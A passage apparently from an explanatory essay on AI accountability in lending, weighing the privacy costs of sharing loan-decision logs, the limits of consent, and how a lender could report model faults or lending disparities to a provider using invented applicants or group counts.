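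Sharing logs would give outsiders more information, but the logs are sensitive. A full record of the loan decision includes the applicant's income, debts and divorce. Keeping it longer makes it more useful for appeals but also increases the damage a leak could do. Chaturvedi and colleagues list five conflicts that no existing rule or standard resolves, including the one between traceability and privacy. They suggest controlling access to the records and separating what an organisation keeps internally from what it discloses.

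Consent is a weak answer to the privacy objection in this setting. When Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it used only accounts that had opted in to data use. A lender that opted in would be agreeing on behalf of applicants who may not know which company's model processed their files.

The lender could report many faults without sharing real files. It could invent an applicant with a permanent contract starting in June, confirm that the model leaves the contract out, and send the provider that example. The provider could then reproduce the fault and test a repair. A disparity in who gets loans is harder to report this way, because it may depend on the lender's actual mix of applicants. The lender could send counts by group and model version, but if a small lender has only two or three applicants in a group, the counts may reveal who was refused.
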